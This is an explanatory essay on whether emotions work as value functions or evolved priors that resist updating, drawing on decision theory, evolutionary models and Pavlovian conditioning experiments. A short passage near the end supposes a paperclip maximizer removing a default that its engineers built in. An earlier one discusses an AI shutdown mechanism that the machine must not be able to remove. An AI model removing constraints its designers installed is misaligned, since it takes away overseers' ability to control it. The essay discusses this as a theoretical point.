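In November 2025 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described a case much like Elliot's in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He remembered reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution "hardcoded" how emotions influence the human value function, and that people may need this influence to act effectively.

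Like Stockfish, an agent with a value function can stop its search early and use an estimate. Suppose two players have 20 moves left in a game, with two options at each move. The game can continue in $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways. Instead of checking them all, the first player could look only two moves ahead and estimate the chance of winning from each resulting position.

| First player's move | Opponent's reply | Estimated chance of winning |
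|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 50% |
| Left | Right | 45% |
| Right | Left | 30% |
| Right | Right | 60% |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the first player. Moving left therefore gives a 45% chance and moving right gives 30%, so the first player should move left. The player made four estimates but needed only three, because once one reply to moving right was found to give only 30%, the other could not change the choice.

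The estimates can be wrong. If the 30% position means losing a piece but leads to a forced win ten moves later, the player has missed the better move. A value function saves time but risks such mistakes, so it is worth having only if it is accurate enough.

Sutskever was talking mainly about learning. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a system may take thousands of steps before it gets a score for its final answer, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, it can detect after a thousand steps that an approach isn't working and immediately learn not to start on that approach in the future. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game.

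Sutskever also suggested that emotions stay useful in the modern world because they are simple, and simple things tend to work across many situations. He gave hunger as a possible exception, since it guides people badly where food is plentiful. But he said that developers at the time made little use of value functions in training, and that anything a system can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. On his account, then, a value function is an aid to efficiency, though an important one when there is a deadline, because slowness can then be fatal.

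Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepted part of the comparison. He pointed out that emotions carry more information than a single number and can draw attention to something a person has missed. But he thought that an agent sufficiently aware of its situation would need emotions only to signal them to others. A human who suddenly loses them is in a different position, having relied on them for information and for settling uncertain choices. This is a good reply to the argument from brain damage. Removing the value function from a chess program built around it would make the program play terribly, but that wouldn't show that every chess program needs the same one.

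### Keeping or dropping a thought

In the introduction to the *Valence series*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes in more detail how such a signal could work in the brain. He uses "valence" for a signal that evaluates whatever thought a person is having. If someone thinks "I could open the window right now" and the valence is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and picks another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise turns in a random direction.

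This saves computation because the person doesn't need a complete list of options. If one idea in five is good enough, someone who tries ideas at random will find a good one after five attempts on average, even if there are thousands to choose from. But they may stop at an acceptable idea and never think of the best one.

In Byrnes's account, valence is partly a value function and partly a reward. As a value function, it can make the thought of walking to a shop appealing to a hungry person who expects to get sweets there. But inborn circuits also make valence negative in response to pain, whatever the person has learned to expect. This clarifies Sutskever's suggestion that evolution built something into human evaluation.

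Valence in this sense is closer to wanting than to liking. Someone solving an equation may think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and drop the idea without an unpleasant feeling. Byrnes says it should seem "almost tautological" that people do something exactly when the thought of it has positive valence. If so, a program that keeps plans with positive scores and discards the rest has something very like valence. The account gives no reason to think it must also have pleasure or fear.

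### Whether very capable agents must have emotions

In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) suggests that emotions may be indispensable to any general intelligence. An agent that can do many things has to decide how to spend its time. It can't calculate the best course for its whole life, because looking further ahead can require exponentially more computation. Humans manage because their emotions set the goal they pursue at any given moment. A parent may try to beat a rival at chess, but secretly try to lose to a child.

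Gros connects this with brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which spread through large regions of the brain and change how those regions operate. An animal may be focused and decisive in one state, and curious and easily distracted in another. He also observes that more intelligent animals seem to have more emotions, and speculates that superhuman machines would be "hyper-emotional".

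Gros (2021), in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, makes the claim more firmly, but only about what emotions do; the machine's emotions need not feel like a human's. He outlines a program that chooses which game to play next. The program might classify a game as boring if its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 70%, and as challenging if that estimate was very low for a while. It also has a "character", a target for how often it should classify its games as satisfying, challenging or boring.

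Suppose the program finds chess satisfying 60% of the time, challenging 10% and boring 30%, while the figures for Go are 40%, 50% and 10%. If the target for its character is 50% satisfying, 30% challenging and 20% boring, it can match that exactly by playing each game half the time. The program could add a third activity, such as a chat room, without needing a new kind of emotion.

A maximizer would have no reason to adopt this target. If it earned three credits per game of Go and two per game of chess, it would play only Go, because alternating would lower its average to 2.5. Gros acknowledges that a program without emotional constraints would settle on the most profitable option after enough exploration. His program shows that emotions defined by their function can divide up an agent's time. To show that they are necessary for this, he would have to rule out other approximate methods, such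 as keeping a rough, updated estimate of the credits each activity earns per hour.

Gros's comparison of animals doesn't rule them out either. Intelligent animals inherited their emotional systems from common ancestors, so these species are not independent tests of what intelligence requires. Gros also doubts that anyone could write down a single long-term utility function for a general intelligence. That is a serious problem for modelling people, but a paperclip maximizer's goal is easy to state. The hard part for the machine is predicting which actions serve that goal.

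### What would make a shortcut an emotion

A limited agent needs fast evaluation, but that doesn't mean it needs emotion, because it can use a learned estimate of outcomes, which is a belief. For example, a chess program's estimate that a position has a 60% chance of winning can be right or wrong, and training can correct it. In *On Valence*, Carruthers similarly argues that in humans and animals, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state represents something's value and is not a command to seek more or less of the experience. If he is right, even feelings work partly by carrying information, which a machine might hold in another form.

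Calling every estimate a belief may be as empty as calling every estimate an emotion, unless emotions do something that ordinary estimates don't. One difference may be that emotions affect more of the agent. Fear interrupts what a person is doing, narrows attention and prepares the body to run, often before the person has compared any options. A chess program's estimate affects only its analysis and its choice of move. The same emotion can also arise in very different activities. Gros notes that playing the violin badly and getting a speeding ticket can both cause frustration.

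These differences are matters of degree. A phone in low-battery mode dims its screen, slows its processor and postpones updates, whatever its owner is using it for. This mode affects the whole system, but it still looks more like a setting than an emotion.

An emotion is easier to distinguish from a belief when the two conflict. Someone standing at the edge of a glass floor high in a tower may be certain that it will hold and still be unable to step onto it. The belief alone cannot explain this behaviour, because the fear persists even though the person believes the floor is safe. The fear affects the person's choice separately from their estimate of the danger, and in this case it makes the choice worse.

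A fast estimate that responded fully to evidence would save computation without this drawback. But revising an estimate also takes computation. An agent that reconsidered every judgement whenever it had a doubt could use up the time its shortcuts had saved, so limited computation gives it some reason to treat a few judgements as settled.

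## Emotions as prior beliefs about policies that resist updating

An animal may be better off inheriting some judgements than learning them. A young monkey that tried to learn from experience whether snakes are dangerous might die on its first attempt. But its ancestors met snakes for millions of years, and those that kept away probably left more descendants.

The main counter-claim to Yudkowsky's argument is that emotions are prior beliefs about which policies work, formed by generations of selection. On this view, emotions are useful partly because one lifetime's evidence cannot easily overwrite them. No author seems to have put the claim in exactly these words, but several have come close.

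In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes a formal parallel between natural selection and learning from evidence. The share of a population that carries a gene corresponds to a prior probability, and the gene's effect on reproduction corresponds to new evidence. Suppose 1% of a population has a gene for avoiding snakes, and those animals leave 10% more offspring than the rest. Ignoring the complications of sexual reproduction, the odds that an animal has the gene start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 97 generations, more than 99% of the population avoids snakes. Someone who started with the same odds and saw 97 pieces of evidence, each favouring avoidance by a factor of 1.1, would end up equally confident. But no animal had to learn anything, and selection also works through fatal bites, from which the bitten animal can't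 learn.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that emotions apply this inherited information. An emotion sorts a new situation into a type that recurred in ancestral life and switches the animal into a mode that suited that type. The details of the emotion reflect the statistics of those ancestral situations, so each person "meets the present only as a version of the past". *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) builds a similar idea into a computer model. In place of natural selection, an outer learning process that optimizes only for longer survival shapes the agent's emotions.

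### Why a taste and not a piece of knowledge

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) offers an explanation of why selection, if it can accumulate information about snakes, did not simply give animals a belief about the risk and let them reason from it. Mutations can easily make some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection then favours the animals whose taste leads them to leave the most offspring. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. A person also cannot learn from experience which nutrients lead to healthy births, because one life contains too few births.

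In their model, an agent decides whether to accept an option such as eating some food. It estimates how much accepting would change its chance of success, meaning survival and reproduction, and adds a fixed utility for the act of eating. It eats if the total is positive. Suppose eating would raise the chance of success by 3 percentage points, but the agent believes it would lower it by 2. If success has a utility of 1 and the act of eating has a utility of 0.04, the total is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the agent eats. If it believed that eating would lower its chance of success by 10 points because a jealous rival was guarding the food, the total would be −0.06 and it would not eat. The taste for food therefore corrects small errors without making the agent ignore strong evidence.

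Samuelson and Swinkels prove that an agent that processes its information perfectly does best if it cares only about success and gets no utility from actions themselves. With rare exceptions, any imperfection in that processing makes some utility for actions worth having. The right amount depends only on what the agent fails to understand, so an agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship.

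The taste should also be stronger where the agent's own information is worse. A hunter can observe this year's migrations, but many years of plenty reveal little about whether a famine will come next year. The hunter's judgement that a trip is too dangerous therefore deserves more trust than the judgement that he doesn't need to eat the steak in front of him. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why temptation depends on what is in front of people, with cashews harder to resist in a bowl than in the pantry.

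In a footnote, they come very close to the counter-claim. Citing the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, they write that evolution removes some responses to danger, such as freezing, from an animal's cognitive control "precisely because evolution's prior 'belief' is strong".

In the preliminary draft *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) reach a similar result by treating natural selection as a designer who cannot talk to the individual. The designer has information about what stays constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, while the individual has local information, such as where the prey is. Under certain conditions, the individual makes the best use of both kinds of information if its utility is its number of offspring plus a term that depends only on its actions.

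The extra term matters more when the inherited information is more precise. Suppose the inherited information points to eating 10 units of food and the individual's own observations point to 4. If the inherited information is three times as precise as the observations, the best amount is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 units. An individual that cared only about offspring and lacked the inherited information would eat 4, so it needs a taste for food that raises this to 8.5. An individual with all the information would not need that taste.

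Both models therefore support the counter-claim for animals and Yudkowsky's argument for ideal agents. They also show that inherited information can improve choices when it is encoded as a utility for certain actions, without becoming a belief.

### Learning about snakes

A simple example shows what stubbornness can gain. Suppose an animal gains 1 by handling a snake safely, perhaps because it can eat it, and loses 1,000 if the snake bites. If the chance of a bite is $p$, handling is worth

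$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 1000 = 1 - 1001p$$

so handling pays only if the risk is below 1 in 1,001. The true risk is 1%, which makes each handling worth −9.01 on average.

Suppose two learners both start by estimating the risk at 1%. The first has a weak prior, Beta(0.01, 0.99), equivalent to one encounter with a snake. The second has a strong prior, Beta(10, 990), equivalent to 10 bites in 1,000 encounters. At first, both watch other animals handle snakes.

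After 10 safe encounters, the first learner's estimate falls to 0.01/11, or 1 in 1,100, and it starts handling snakes. This is the usual outcome, since about 90% of such learners will see no bites in their first 10 encounters. On average, the learner then handles 99 snakes safely before one bites it, for a net loss of 901. If it survives, it needs about 900 more safe encounters before it handles snakes again.

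The second learner would have to see 9,011 safe encounters in a row before its estimate, 10/(1,000 + 9,011), fell below 1/1,001. With a true risk of 1%, a run that long will practically never happen. Both learners began with the same estimate and updated it by the same rule, so their results differ only because one held that estimate more firmly.

Suppose the animals then move to an island where the snakes are harmless. An animal with the weak prior loses almost nothing, because it starts handling snakes after 10 encounters. An animal with the strong prior would need 173 years to change its mind if it met one snake a week. In practice it would probably take longer, because an animal that avoids snakes sees little of how they behave.

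### Holding a prior at the right strength

Yudkowsky's side can reasonably reply to this example that a strong prior is still a belief, and that an ideal agent would hold it exactly as firmly as the evidence warrants. Suppose half of all animals are born where handling a snake carries a 1% risk and half where it carries none. Each animal meets 1,000 snakes in its life, and each time it either handles the snake or watches another animal do so. An agent that knew all this would start handling snakes after 219 safe encounters, when the chance that it lived in the dangerous place had fallen below 10%.

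| Learner | Safe encounters needed | Average result, dangerous place | Result, harmless place | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prior | 10 | −815 | 990 | 88 |
| Strong prior | 9,011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the two possibilities | 219 | −100 | 781 | 341 |

The informed agent does much better than the other two. If more than about 55% of animals were born in the dangerous place, the strong prior would do better than the weak one, but the informed agent would still do at least as well as both. A strong prior is therefore useful only in comparison with one that is too weak.

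In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines people who eat because they have reasoned that food is necessary for reproduction, and who would stop eating candy if it became harmful. He explains that natural selection didn't produce such people because a powerful enough consequentialist is hard to build. So he can accept that human emotions contain inherited information and still deny that a well-designed maximizer would need them.

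A prior can also resist evidence by changing how the learner perceives it. Alexander (2021) calls such beliefs "trapped priors" and gives phobias as an example. Someone who is terrified of dogs may find meeting a calm dog frightening, and come away with the fear confirmed. In the snake example, suppose the second learner is so afraid that it remembers one in every 100 harmless encounters as an attack. On the island, where no snake ever bites, its estimate would stay at about 1% however many snakes it met. Gradual exposure therapy tries to prevent this by starting with encounters mild enough to feel safe.

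An ideal agent could have a strong prior but not a trapped one. If it has a strong prior that something is dangerous, it still counts each safe encounter correctly but weighs it against a long record, so enough safe encounters will change its belief. If emotions are trapped priors, their resistance to evidence is partly an error, though the error could still be useful to an animal that would otherwise change its beliefs too easily.

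### A prior on actions

In the remaining version of the counter-claim, an emotion is a prior about actions instead of facts, and the agent's own reasoning cannot revise it. The neuroscientists Dayan and Seymour (2009) describe built-in behaviour in roughly this way in *Values and actions in aversion*. People and animals can learn almost any action that brings about what they want, but learning has a downside. Evolution seems to have added Pavlovian responses, which are powerful but inflexible inborn reactions to predicted reward or harm. These interact with learned choices in ways that can be helpful, neutral or harmful.

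A formula from reinforcement learning shows how this kind of prior differs from a belief. Let $Q(a)$ be the agent's estimate of the expected utility of action $a$, and let default(a) be the probability with which it would take that action without thinking. The agent chooses its probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\text{default}(a)}$$

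The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence from the default policy, which is zero if the agent follows the default and grows as it departs from it. The number $\beta$ sets how much influence the agent's reasoning has. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \text{default}(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Suppose the default probability of handling a snake is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the agent estimates that handling it is better by 2 than leaving it alone. With β = 1, the odds are multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4, and the agent handles the snake with probability 28%. With β = 3, they are multiplied by $e^6$, about 403, and the probability is 96%. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes an ordinary maximizer.

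The default differs most clearly from a belief when the agent is certain. An agent certain that a snake is harmless values handling it at 1. With β = 1, its odds of handling the snake are $e$ to 19, a probability of one in eight. More evidence can't raise that probability, because the agent is already certain. The learner with the strong prior, by contrast, would handle every snake once it had seen 9,011 safe encounters. The person who knows that the glass floor will hold and still can't step onto it behaves more like the agent with the default.

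Such a default can protect an agent from its own mistakes. After 10 safe encounters, the learner with the weak prior values handling a snake at 0.09, but the true value is −9.01. Without a default, it handles every snake and loses an average of 9.01 per encounter. With a 5% default and β = 1, it handles about 5.4% of the snakes and loses an average of 0.49 per encounter. On the island, the same default makes it miss seven eighths of what it could gain from snakes, even after it is certain that they are harmless.

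The default also acts like a distaste. With β = 1, a 5% default discourages handling as much as subtracting 2.94 from its value would, since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of the 19-to-1 odds against handling. With β = 3, the equivalent distaste is 0.98. This distaste resembles the fixed utility for actions in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. The no-gain argument applies to both, but both can help an agent whose estimates are wrong in a predictable direction.

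The formula describes behaviour and isn't evidence that brains calculate anything like it. It also makes the agent choose partly at random, which is a strange way to model a response to a snake. Real fear might work more like a threshold that the advantage of acting against it has to exceed.

### The surgeon's appendix

Pain is the clearest example of something that doesn't behave like a term in a sum. In 1961 Leonid Rogozov, a doctor at a Soviet base in Antarctica, removed his own appendix because nobody else there could. Suppose the pain of such an operation has a utility of −50 and survival has a utility of 10,000. If pain were just another term, the total would be 9,950, and the operation would be as easy to bear as paying a $50 fee to collect $10,000. Paying the fee takes no struggle, but a surgeon in this position has to struggle against the pain with every cut, even though the decision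 was never in doubt.

Pain seems to enter the surgeon's calculation as a cost and also to keep pushing towards stopping after the calculation is finished. The surgeon does operate, but someone who expected to gain only a little from an operation might refuse it because of the pain. The default-policy formula can represent the continuing push as a high default probability of putting down the scalpel. Because this default applies again at each moment, long tasks are much harder than short ones. An agent that continued with a probability of 96% at each step, independently, would complete 100 steps only about 2% of the time. A surgeon whose life depends on the operation can finish it because continuing has a far larger advantage to set against the default.

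Gwern argues that pain has to be intrusive because people would otherwise find reasons to ignore it. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing artificial pain systems for people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. Gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the system gave them electric shocks instead, some switched it off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

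These patients had the information that pain would have given them, but it was not enough. Gwern concludes that people's reasoning is too poor, and their priors too weak, for them to be trusted with a switch. This differs slightly from the claim that emotions *are* strong priors, since it treats pain as a substitute for priors that people lack. In practice the two claims are nearly equivalent, because in both a fixed motivation compensates for beliefs that would change too easily.

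The push also seems separable from the sensation. Gwern quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on patients who receive morphine after a pain has begun. Many report that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. If so, the protection comes from minding the pain, and a patient who feels pain without minding it is in much the same position as one of Brand's patients with a warning glove.

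But Brand's patients are evidence about people, who often give too much weight to what is convenient now. A maximizer that estimated the later damage correctly would heed the glove's warning whenever that was worth it, and would have no reason to switch the glove off when it was useful. It would also be right to ignore the warning sometimes, for instance to pull someone out of a fire.

Gwern considers a mind, imagined by Morsella, that would enjoy running over burning sand if that was the best way to reach water. He objects that the plan might be wrong. If the water wasn't there, the mind might run happily until it was crippled. This danger is serious if the mind's only sign of damage is a feeling, and its plans can change that feeling. A mind with an independent damage sensor could notice that its feet were burning faster than expected and revise the plan. The mind needs a damage signal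 that is unaffected by its plans, but the signal could be a measurement and need not push the mind to stop.

### When shielding pays

Protecting a policy from one's own reasoning is most useful when a mistake cannot be undone. The learner with the weak prior becomes cautious again after the first bite, but only if it survives. If a mistake would only lose it a few berries, it can experiment with little risk, and a default that resists updating would only slow its learning.

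Shielding a prior from updating also helps when the available evidence is misleading. If 1 in 100 snake encounters causes harm, most learners will get through ten unharmed, which is poor evidence about the risk. Slow damage is misleading in a similar way, because an athlete who plays on an injured knee gets the benefit at once and the harm years later. An agent whose beliefs accounted for such delays would not need the shielding, but learning to account for them from the same misleading experience is hard.

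The third case is unreliable reasoning. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky defends rules that a person should follow even when breaking them seems right, such as never murdering an innocent person who has helped you. He compares this to an AI that shuts down automatically under certain conditions, without its goal system recalculating whether it should.

Suppose breaking such a rule is right in one situation out of 10,000, and a person recognizes that case but also wrongly finds an exception in 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 situations, the person will conclude about 101 times that they should break the rule, and be right once. They should therefore ignore these conclusions, unless the one real exception matters more than the 100 false ones combined.

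An ideal agent that knew these figures would reach the same conclusion by calculation. It could even predict that its later reasoning would go wrong and install the shield in advance, because doing so had the highest expected utility. The harder case is an agent that estimates its own error rate with the same reasoning that makes the errors. Someone who has talked himself into a murder has probably also talked himself into believing that this time his judgement is sound. A shield helps here because it doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own reliability. (It may also make others readier to trust the agent, which is a separate advantage.)

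The shield need not be an emotion. Yudkowsky's automatic shutdown works like a fuse, and nothing in his description involves fear. In people, guilt and horror may make such rules hard to break, since mutations could build on feelings that were already there. A machine's designer could choose a simpler mechanism, provided the machine could not remove it as easily as Brand's patients switched off the shocks.

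### When the environment changes

An emotion that resists updating can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, collect examples of emotions that now lower people's chances of surviving and reproducing. An inborn fear of closed spaces could have protected people from deep caves and dense undergrowth. Today, someone with a strong version of this fear may avoid lifts, underground trains and any job that requires them.

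Culture can preserve outdated emotions too. Sripada and Stich describe experiments by Nisbett and Cohen in which a large man bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. White students from the American South were more likely to react with anger than amusement, while northerners were more likely to be amused. The southerners' testosterone and cortisol, a stress hormone, also rose much more. Nisbett and Cohen trace this to herding communities, where animals were easy to steal, the law was weak, and a reputation for violence protected a man's property. But the students were at the University of Michigan, and their families had mostly given up herding generations earlier.

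Not every bad emotional response is out of date. People and rats can develop a lasting disgust for a food after a single bout of nausea, even if they ate it up to 12 hours earlier. About 30% of Americans report such an aversion, and many of the foods are harmless. Sripada and Stich think the mechanism was useful in the past and may still be, because avoiding a few good foods does less harm than eating a poisonous one twice. The aversion also complicates the idea that emotions resist updating, because it takes only one experience to acquire, though it may take many to lose.

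De Sousa (2006) objects more generally, in *Restoring Emotion's Bad Rep*, that even where the environment hasn't changed, natural selection favoured emotions that spread genes, which benefits individuals only by accident. De Sousa compares this to masters' interest in their slaves, which extends only to keeping them fit for work. Small children everywhere like McDonald's food because its mixture of fat, protein, salt and sugar once helped people survive, but murderous rage may also have helped some men pass on their genes. An emotion could therefore accurately reflect which policies spread genes in the past and still be bad for the person who has it.

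How well a policy worked may also depend on what other animals were doing. An aggressive animal does well when most of its species back down from fights, but backing down does better when most are aggressive. Selection can then settle on a mixture of the two, which de Sousa points out need not be good for anyone. An animal born with a firm disposition to fight has inherited a disposition that was about as successful as backing down, not the discovery that fighting is the best policy.

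De Sousa connects the stubbornness of emotions with Descartes's remark that the passions are useful because they strengthen thoughts and make them last, and harmful because they do the same for thoughts a person would do better to drop. The counter-claim is justified only if there is some reason to expect that the lasting thoughts are mostly the useful ones. Natural selection gives such a reason for animals that live as their ancestors did and whose aims overlap with reproduction.

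A paperclip maximizer would meet neither condition automatically. Suppose engineers bred its control system over many generations by copying the machines that lasted longest, and gave it a firm default against damaging itself. The default would be useful as long as staying intact led to more paperclips. But if the machine could make 1,000 extra paperclips by melting itself down, the default would hold it back, and the machine would be right, by its own goal, to remove the default. If the engineers instead copied the machines that made the most paperclips, the default would serve the machine's goal better, though they could also put the information into its beliefs, as with the unreliable suppliers.

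## Experiments on built-in responses to reward and threat

Animals and people have some inborn responses that they find hard to suppress even when the responses lose them food or money. These are the closest thing researchers have measured to a stubborn prior about which policies work. The experiments bear on whether such a response helps an animal that still has a lot to learn and, separately, whether it would help an agent that already had the information the response reflects.

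### Approaching food that approach takes away

Psychologists distinguish two ways learning can control behaviour. In instrumental control, an animal learns what its actions lead to, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. In Pavlovian control, the animal learns only what a signal predicts, and the prediction triggers an inborn response. Once a dog has learned that meat follows a bell, it salivates when it hears the bell, even though the meat will come whether or not it salivates.

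Many actions, such as walking towards food, can come under either kind of control, so it takes a special experiment to tell the two kinds apart. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes one with pigeons. The experimenters light up a key shortly before food arrives. The pigeons start to peck the key, although the food comes whether or not they peck. They start pecking reliably sooner than pigeons that get food only for pecking. Then the experimenters change the rule, so that a peck on the lit key cancels the food for that trial. The pigeons peck less than before, but they don't stop, so they miss food they could have had. Psychologists call this negative automaintenance.

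Other animals have similar trouble. In one experiment, newborn chicks struggled to learn to walk away from a cup of food that retreated whenever they approached it. Animals trained to drop an object into a chute for food did it well at first, but later could not let go of the object. A dog that starts far from a fence with food behind it will run around the fence and eat, but a dog that starts close to the fence runs straight at the food and never reaches it.

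These responses fit the counter-claim well. Approaching whatever predicts food is a good policy almost everywhere outside a laboratory, and a pigeon born with it doesn't have to discover it. But a pigeon that already understood the experimenters' rule would eat more without this response.

### How an expectation of food enters a choice

Dayan and colleagues built a model of this conflict. The pigeon learns three numbers by trial and error: the food it gets on an average trial ($v$), the food it gets after pecking ($q_{\text{peck}}$) and the food it gets after holding back ($q_{\text{hold}}$). The instrumental part of the choice depends on the difference between the last two. The Pavlovian part is a pull towards the key that equals $v$, so the pull is stronger when the pigeon expects more food. A weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence the Pavlovian part has:

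$$P(\text{hold}) = \sigma\big(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_{\text{hold}} - q_{\text{peck}}) - \omega v]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half, and $\mu$ sets how sharply the pigeon favours the stronger tendency. Once the pigeon has learned the rule, $q_{\text{hold}}$ is 1 and $q_{\text{peck}}$ is 0. It eats exactly when it holds back, so $v$ equals the probability of holding back, which makes the equation solvable. Dayan and colleagues ran simulations with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and $\mu$ = 5. The other rows follow from the same formula.

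| Pavlovian weight ω | Trials on which the pigeon holds back and eats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

The pigeon's estimates are correct in every row, so more evidence about the rule would not help. It has learned that pecking brings nothing and holding back brings food, but with a weight of 0.8 it still pecks on most trials. The default policy in the snake example had the same effect, except that its pull was constant. Here the pull weakens as food becomes rarer, which is why even a pigeon under purely Pavlovian control sometimes eats.

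A second simulation uses a longer task, in which an agent in a grid of 8 by 12 squares knows the way to some food behind a fence. Then a light that used to signal food comes on in another part of the grid. The agent still goes to the food if the Pavlovian weight is small, but heads for the light from almost anywhere if the weight is large. At intermediate weights, its path depends on where it starts. Dayan and colleagues compare this to a person whose route to work bends towards a bakery. The two systems in the model can have the same goals, but the Pavlovian one has very few actions to pursue them with, mainly approach and withdrawal.

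Planning may weaken these pulls. The animals with the chute got worse with practice, and Dayan and colleagues suggest that this happened as planning gave way to habit. A planner can foresee that holding on to the object will lose it the food, while a habit stores only how well an action has worked. If that is right, an expected-utility maximizer that looks ahead should be among the agents least prone to this misbehaviour. Dayan and colleagues thought the idea would be easy to test, but didn't test it.

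### Sorting mushrooms for money

People have similar biases. In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence in Instrumental and Pavlovian* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011), 46 people sorted pictures of mushrooms on a computer. In one half, they could click on a mushroom to collect it, or do nothing. In the other half, they could reject it, or do nothing and keep it. To reject a mushroom, 24 people moved the cursor away and clicked in an empty box, and the other 22 let go of the mouse button.

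The participants learned by trial and error which mushrooms to act on. A correct response usually won €0.20, and a wrong one usually lost the same amount. Acting was correct for half of the mushrooms in each part, so collecting and rejecting paid equally well. The participants then watched abstract patterns, each paired with a tone and a fixed result, from a win of €1 to a loss of €1. Finally, they sorted mushrooms again with these patterns filling the background.

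The patterns had nothing to do with the mushrooms, and people were told to carry on as before, but patterns that had come with wins made them more likely to collect a mushroom and less likely to reject one. Patterns that had come with losses had the opposite effect. The effect on collecting appeared in 45 of the 46 people. The effect on rejecting appeared in only 30, when chance would produce about 23, so it was reliable for the group but not for individuals.

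The same pleasant pattern encouraged one rewarded action and discouraged another, depending on whether the action was an approach or a withdrawal, as one would expect from a prior about kinds of action. This difference would not be explained if the pattern simply made people more active or made any rewarded action seem more attractive. Participants were also reluctant to reject mushrooms before any patterns appeared, although they learned from the results of both actions equally fast.

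Huys and colleagues interpret such biases as priors that reduce how much an animal has to try out and calculate. This matters most near a threat, where trying things out is dangerous. But their experiment could not show this benefit, because the patterns carried no information about the mushrooms and participants did best by ignoring them.

### Whether experience can weaken the bias

Huys and colleagues considered weighting each system by its certainty, but did not know how to calculate that certainty for the Pavlovian system. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed a way to set the balance between the systems. On their theory, the brain compares two accounts of its environment. In the simpler account, the chance of a reward depends only on what the person sees, while in the other it also depends on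 what the person does.

The richer account can describe everything the simpler one can, but it has more quantities to estimate, so chance can more easily distort its estimates when there have been few trials. Bayes' theorem allows for this automatically, because an account that is compatible with many different results has to give each a lower probability, and so gains less support when one of them happens.

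For example, suppose someone presses a button on half of the trials and holds back on the other half. At the start, they consider the two accounts equally likely and, within each account, every reward rate equally likely.

| Rewards after pressing | Rewards after holding back | Account with more support | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Simpler: actions don't matter | 2.0 to 1 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Simpler: actions don't matter | 1.4 to 1 |
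| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Richer: actions matter | 16 to 1 |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Richer: actions matter | 9 to 1 |

In the second row, pressing seems to work better, but 20 trials are too few to rule out luck. The same proportions over 200 trials favour the richer account. Dorfman and Gershman's model uses the probability of the simpler account as the weight on the Pavlovian response, which in their task is to press when a reward seems likely.

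They tested this in two online experiments. Participants saw three coloured shapes, one at a time, and decided whether to press the space bar. Pressing for the first shape and not pressing for the second each earned a small bonus 75% of the time. The third shape varied how much control participants had. In the high-control condition, pressing for it earned the bonus 80% of the time. In the low-control condition, pressing and not pressing each earned it half of the time. They measured bias as how much more accurate participants were on the first shape than on the second.

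The first experiment compared two groups, totaling 185 people after the researchers excluded poor performers. In the second, 129 people went through both conditions. The bias was stronger under low control in both experiments, as the theory predicts, but the differences were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant. There was better evidence that the bias changes with experience. The bias shrank over the trials in both experiments, and a model whose Pavlovian weight changed with the evidence explained people's choices much better than one in which each person's weight was fixed.

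So people can quickly update at least part of the bias, since they saw each shape only 40 times per condition. In the version of the model that Dorfman and Gershman chose, people start with a weak prior, with odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the simpler account. This counts against the idea that experience hardly shifts such responses. However, experience changes only how much influence the response has. In the model, a prediction of reward always favours pressing, no matter how often holding back has worked better.

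The stakes were also low. Participants could win small sums but not lose money, and the researchers did not test punishments, so a fear of snakes might weaken far more slowly. Dorfman and Gershman also mention evidence that people learn faster from rewards for acting than from rewards for doing nothing, which would explain part of the bias without a separate Pavlovian system.

In this theory, the Pavlovian response is useful only while an agent is unsure how much control it has. If the agent knew that its actions mattered, it would do best to choose them by their consequences, and if it knew that they didn't, every response would be equally good.

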